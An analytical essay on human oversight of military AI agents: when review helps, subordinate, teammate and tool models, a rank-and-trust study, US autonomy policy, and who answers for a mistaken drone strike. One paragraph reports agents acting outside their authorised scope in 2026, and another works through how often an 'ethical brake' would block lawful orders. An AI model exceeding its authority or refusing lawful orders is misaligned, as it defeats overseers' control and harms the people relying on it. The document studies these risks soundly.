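More human review is not always safer. In *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement rely on outdated assumptions about how much time people have and assume that people judge better than machines. She opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system could engage incoming missiles by itself, but the crew has set it to require permission, as is normal in peacetime. When the crew sounds the alarm, less than five seconds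 remain, and the missiles hit. Smith and colleagues similarly argue for AI without human oversight where decisions must be made within seconds, provided the AI is aligned with trusted decision-makers.

A calculation shows when the argument would hold, though the fictional attack itself is not evidence. Suppose a ship's defences stop 90 percent of missiles if they fire at once and 50 percent if they wait for a human check. The check prevents 80 percent of mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. A missile that gets through kills 300 people, and a mistaken attack kills two. Firing at once then saves an average of 120 lives for each real missile, while the check saves an average of 1.6 lives for each friendly aircraft. The ship should therefore fire without a check if the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1.3 percent.

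If the missile would kill only five people, for instance at a small outpost, the chance has to be above about 44 percent. The threshold also rises if a mistaken shot could start a war, a danger Montgomery recognises in the South China Sea. The right amount of review therefore depends on where the weapon is and what is flying nearby, so a setting that suits a ship under attack could be disastrous beside a busy air base.

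Limited review can also do better in slower work. In the example of the agent that makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, 5 percent of them wrong, the 20 reviewers who check a random fifth let through 950 correct recommendations and 42 wrong ones. Without the agent, the same 20 people might make 200 decisions an hour and get 2 percent wrong, or 196 correct and four wrong. The agent adds 754 correct decisions and 38 wrong ones, so it is worth using unless a wrong decision does more than about 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

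A commander would probably accept that ratio for deliveries of drinking water, because a lorry sent to the wrong camp can turn round, but she probably should not accept it for air strikes. The calculation also treats the 42 mistakes as independent. If they all come from the same outdated map, they could fall on one neighbourhood within the hour, before reviewers find a reason in their sample to stop the agent.

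## Is a subordinate the right model for an agent, and who answers for the decision?

If dozens of mistaken strikes hit one neighbourhood within an hour, residents will want to know who is responsible. The Army Research Laboratory compares an agent to a soldier, which suggests that responsibility lies up the chain of command, with the supervisor who gave the agent its task. But a soldier who carries out an unlawful attack also answers for it personally, and an agent cannot. Some researchers object for a different reason: designers who think mainly about who is in charge neglect how people and machines depend on each other.

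Researchers and armed forces have also described the agent as a teammate, a tool and one party in an interdependent activity. An example shows how machines built on these models would differ. Suppose an armed drone is flying ahead of a supply convoy, and its camera shows two men digging beside a culvert, a drain under the road. They may be burying a bomb or clearing the drain. The lorries will reach them in six minutes. An operator supervises the drone's agent, and her commander wants the convoy to get through on time without civilian deaths.

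### Subordinate, teammate or tool

Barnes and colleagues treat the agent as a subordinate to which the operator gives the commander's intent and a set of limits. At the culvert, the agent could move the drone for a better view without asking, and it could propose stopping the convoy, but it could not fire unless she ordered it to. The designer would have to provide a way to enter intent and limits, a rule for whose decision takes precedence, and a warning for orders that look dangerous. The model's main advantage is that it settles beforehand who prevails in a disagreement. It also suits an organisation that already assigns duties by rank.

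Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue for treating the agent as a teammate. They observe that a pilot will trust an autopilot with her life but would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced her wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot does a fixed job that she can easily check, but she has to believe that the drone will help when she needs it and that it understands the threats as she does. Lyons and colleagues argue that people deal with this uncertainty through habits of cooperation that evolved in foraging and warfare, and that machines can benefit from those habits.

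An agent built as a teammate would show that it shares the operator's goal and would pass on information before she asked for it. At the culvert, it might detect that she is busy on the radio, tell her that it is keeping the camera on the men's hands, and suggest slowing the convoy while there is still time. Lyons and colleagues cite a study in which people complied twice as often with software that proposed rerouting a drone once they saw its reasons. Higher compliance is an improvement only if the new routes were better, and compliance alone doesn't show that they were.

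This position conflicts with the Army's less than it seems to, because a machine could be a teammate in Lyons and colleagues' sense and still take orders. They expect the organisation to set the team's overall goals, and they accept that a machine with precisely predictable actions may not need social treatment at all.

Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the tool model is common in Western military thinking. For example, a 2018 concept note from the British defence ministry gives people and machines the tasks each does best. Outside the military, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that powerful tools under human control are a better aim than machine teammates.

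A tool that does the same thing every time is easier to check, and people may be less inclined to blame it for their own decisions. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes a study by Malle and colleagues about a military strike. In that study, 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI agent, but only 51 percent were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone. Malle and colleagues suggest that the word "drone" makes people think of a passive metal device.

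At the culvert, a tool would steady the picture, outline the men and measure the hole, but it would not recommend a strike. The designer would concentrate on picture quality and known error rates. Leaving out recommendations should reduce misuse, because wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information in the battlefield experiments. But the operator would have to work out every option herself in six minutes.

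Bode objects that the tool model assumes human and machine strengths are fixed. Having a machine keep watch can create a new weakness, such as an operator whose attention drifts. Software that picks out two men from an hour of footage of an empty road also influences the operator's decision, even if it recommends nothing.

### Starting from what each side needs

*Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, starts from the work that people and agents do together. It divides autonomy into self-sufficiency, or how far an agent can do a task without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. The paper argues that adjustable autonomy and most mixed-initiative systems deal mainly with self-directedness, because they focus on who does a task and who may decide. It adds a third dimension, the agent's ability to support interdependence, which includes both helping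 others and using their help.

To take part in such work, an agent must have some awareness of how its task and people's tasks affect each other, take this into account when it acts, and have the functions to do so. Those functions have to match on both sides, so if a person could help a robot find its way, the robot's navigation software has to accept her guidance.

Johnson and colleagues also distinguish hard from soft dependencies. A robot that must enter a room with only one door has a hard dependency on that door. News that it has started to rain is a soft dependency, because the work can continue without it but might go better with it. Dependencies also require monitoring. For example, someone waiting for a lift has to watch the doors unless a designer has installed a bell to listen for.

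For the culvert, the designer would list what each party needs from the others. The agent can keep the camera on the men, but it lacks the local knowledge, which the operator may have, that villagers clear the drains before the autumn rains. She needs a warning when glare makes the picture unreliable, and the lead driver needs to know the last point at which he can brake safely. To use what she knows, the agent would let her correct its reading of the picture ("that is a pipe, not a shell") and then reassess the threat, rather than only let her approve or reject the strike.

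The evidence in *Coactive Design* is a pilot study of 12 people who played a block game in all-human teams of two to eight. Johnson and colleagues later used the same game to test an agent. Updates on progress and block locations typically made up about 60 percent of the players' communication, and progress updates became dominant as the order of colours grew more complex. Johnson and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from the study, but the later experiment supports the same idea, since coordination got worse when the agent, which did not announce its plans, had the most autonomy.

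Coactive Design does not settle who should prevail if the operator and the agent still disagree about the men. It works better as a design method than as a rule of authority, so a designer can combine it with the Army's model. She could use Coactive Design to decide what the operator and agent exchange, while giving only the operator the power to order a strike.

### How far an agent resembles a soldier

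A good soldier understands the purpose of an order, can refuse an unlawful one and answers for what she does. Agents can partly understand an order's purpose. IMPACT already accepts priorities as well as plans, and a language model can turn "get the convoy through by noon without hurting anyone" into a set of steps. But Barnes and colleagues warn that an agent's model of the world may differ from the operator's, so it may misread her intent. Most soldiers would realise that the commander would rather be late than kill two road workers. An agent that gives too much weight to punctuality might propose the strike, and the designer can prevent this only by foreseeing that punctuality and safety could conflict.

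An agent can in effect refuse an order, because its software can block an action. Barnes and colleagues describe a proposal by Arkin and Ulam to build ethical considerations into a robot's software. Scheutz would go further and have robots reason about moral dilemmas as people do. Barnes and colleagues support "ethical brakes" if the operator can see the rules behind them, but warn that inflexible rules could be disastrous in combat.

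Outright refusal is risky because an agent could block many more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the software recognises 90 percent of unlawful orders but also objects to 2 percent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would block nine unlawful ones and about 200 lawful ones. Some of those 200 might be requests to protect troops under attack. If there is time, pausing to refer a doubtful order to a second officer would be safer. An automatic block makes more sense when the facts are simple, such as when the target's coordinates are on a list of places that nobody may attack.

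An agent's refusal, even when correct, differs from a soldier's. A soldier judges the order herself and takes the consequences of refusing, while an agent applies limits that a developer or commander chose earlier and that someone with the right access can remove.

An agent cannot bear responsibility as a soldier does. A court can imprison a soldier, and knowing this may affect what she does. Engineers can retrain or delete an agent, which may prevent another mistake but does not punish anyone. Bode points out that legal ideas of justice depend on having a human to apply them to.

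The comparison also assumes that the agent obeys. In 2026, developers reported that some agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI withheld a model partly for this reason, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Soldiers sometimes disobey too, but all copies of an agent may have the same fault. Designers should therefore enforce the most important limits outside the agent. For example, the drone's firing circuit could require a signal from the operator's console that the agent cannot send.

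### Low rank and a human face

Calling an agent a subordinate may also affect how people treat it. Gall and Stanton tested this with 31 people recruited through a Facebook advertisement. Participants guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air-traffic game while an agent suggested routes. Each participant held a two-star rank and worked with six agents over 24 short missions. Three agents looked human and three looked like machines, and each group had one agent with one star, one with two and one with three. The human-looking agents also spoke a greeting. All six had error rates of 10 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives.

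Gall and Stanton counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or taking manual control as a lack of trust. By this measure, participants showed trust in only about 21 percent of 8,195 responses. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high for one-star agents as for three-star agents. For example, if people accepted 18 percent of a three-star agent's recommendations, they would accept about 26 percent of a one-star agent's. The odds for machine-looking agents were 0.68 times those for human-looking agents.

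After each mission, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they blamed the agent for errors and problems. They blamed the one-star human-looking agent 0.62 points less than the three-star one, and 0.92 points less in hard missions. The difference in blame between the highest and lowest machine-looking agents was not significant.

The experiment does not support giving military agents a friendly face and a junior rank, because the agents in it were equally reliable. If their appearance changed how often people followed them, people were trusting some agents too much or others too little. Users who blame a junior-looking agent less may also be slower to report its faults.

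The finding about rank is weak. After each mission, participants also rated whether the agent was a leader or a follower, and their answers hardly differed by the agent's rank (p = 0.921). Gall and Stanton therefore urge caution about all the results on rank, although they suspect that participants were rating the agent's performance rather than its rank.

Another problem with the trust measure is that the analysis includes 3,231 responses to three-star agents but only 2,235 to one-star agents, although each rank appeared in the same number of missions. If participants had accepted the same number of recommendations at every rank, the odds ratio between one-star and three-star agents would still have been about 1.6. The extra responses to three-star agents may have been real refusals, or the game may have offered more recommendations in those missions. The paper also concludes that people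 accept more of the blame when they work with a junior agent, but the scale measured only how much they blamed the partner.

### What the rules require

The main US rule on human authority over weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The 2023 version, which replaced the 2012 text, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The directive also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless a specific exemption applies.

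The directive determines which types of weapon need this extra review but, as Lawfare points out, does not ban any. It also sets no fixed level of judgement. "Appropriate" could mean approving every shot over a town, or only switching on a ship's missile defences in open water. This flexibility is useful, but the directive doesn't specify how much time or information the operator at the culvert should have. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal and accountability concerns.

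These terms may soon change. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The 2023 terms apply until a new version replaces them.

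CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system, even though it does not fire anything itself. This would be the most important change for joint decisions. Depending on the wording, it could bring systems such as Maven under the same review as an armed drone.

Congress was also considering a rule in 2026. The draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft has no legal force, and the final act may use different words.

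NATO's 2021 AI strategy is similar to the US directive. It commits members to appropriate judgement and care, and to clear human responsibility, but leaves them to decide what is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want more, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

Principles of this kind do not necessarily reach the people who build the systems. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials in the US Government Accountability Office's survey of military AI projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The review's director distinguished the 2021 memo containing the tenets from a binding department instruction, and noted that some of the projects were at an early stage.

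### Different duties in rescue and policing

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover most robots for bomb disposal and firefighting. The people who use these robots also have different duties from a commander planning an attack. The law of war allows a commander to attack a military target even if she expects some civilian deaths, provided that they are not excessive compared with the military advantage and that she takes precautions to reduce them. A fire commander has no such permission and generally owes reasonable care to both the public and her crew, though the details vary between countries.

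This difference affects what an agent should do when it is uncertain. Doubt about whether the men at the culvert are civilians is a reason not to fire, whereas doubt about whether an object is harmless gives a bomb disposal team reason to treat it as dangerous. A fire commander may fail in her duty by waiting for more information, because people can die in the meantime. Designers can therefore let a disposal agent raise the alarm on its own and let a firefighting agent send an empty robot ahead before anyone approves it, but neither permission would justify letting the drone's agent fire.

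The US Department of Homeland Security also has its own rule. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. The department also requires human oversight when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, such as those on civil rights or health and safety. In the border scenario, the team leader could use the inspection system's warning in deciding whether to detain the driver, but she would also need something else, such as his inconsistent story.

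A revision of this policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. The officer must document the reasons, and a waiver cannot override the law or governmentwide policy. The driver's protection therefore depends partly on who the officer is and how often that person grants waivers.

### Who answers for the strike

Suppose the agent labels the men at the culvert as bomb-layers, the operator approves a strike after 20 seconds, and the strike kills the men, who were clearing the drain. Several parties made decisions that led to the deaths, and each should answer for the decisions it made.

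| Party | What it decided | When it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | To approve the strike | If she ignored signs that a careful operator would have noticed in the time she had |
| Commander | The rules for firing, the pace, and how many drones each operator supervises | If she knew or should have known that operators could not check properly |
| Developer | How to design and test the software | If it hid a fault, or missed one that reasonable testing would have found |
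| State | To field the weapon and send the crew | For any unlawful strike by its forces, even if no individual committed a crime |

These responsibilities can overlap. Even if the developer concealed that its software mistakes pipes for shells, the operator is still at fault for approving a picture in which she could see a pipe.

The developer's position is the least settled. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a US military contractor can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers only the contractor knew about. That test may be hard to apply to a model whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely.

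Government policy may also shift responsibility away from developers. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A government that refuses such limits can less easily argue that the company should have prevented a reckless use. The company should still answer for defects and false claims about accuracy.

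### Shared agency and the commander's answer

Bode argues that working with AI changes the human decision itself, so a list of separate parties misses part of the problem. An agent that selects the picture, labels the men and sets the pace affects what the operator can consider. Bode therefore describes agency as "distributed", meaning that the ability to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and machines. Legal scholars worry that this can leave a "responsibility gap", in which many people contributed to a death but none can fairly answer for it.

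The opposite danger is that one person answers for too much. Bode uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a decision she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Fear of blame may also affect what she decides. In the study by Malle and colleagues, participants judged a human pilot more harshly for cancelling a strike than for launching it, when cancelling would save a child but risk a terrorist attack. An operator who expects this reaction has a reason to approve the strike.

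The usual reply is that commanders have always acted through other people, and the law already covers this. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If she answers for soldiers, who make their own decisions, she should also answer for an agent she chose to use.

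This is persuasive as a moral principle, but the legal doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and an agent cannot form criminal intent. A prosecutor would have to rely on what the commander did, such as ordering strikes while knowing the agent could not tell fighters from farmers. If she used a well-tested agent carefully and it failed in a way nobody could foresee, she might have committed no crime.

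This gap is not new, since an honest mistake by a soldier can also leave nobody guilty. Agents can widen it because a commander may not understand their faults and because one fault can cause many deaths before anyone finds it. The state's responsibility covers part of the gap, since a state can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if nobody is convicted of a crime. The state should also have to withdraw or correct the agent.

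Assigning responsibility fairly depends on good records. For the culvert strike, investigators would need to know what the operator saw, how long she had to decide, which options the agent left out and who had set its limits. If the record shows that there was glare on the picture and that five other drones needed her attention, they should question the commander who assigned her all six. If it shows only that she pressed "approve", she will probably take the blame.
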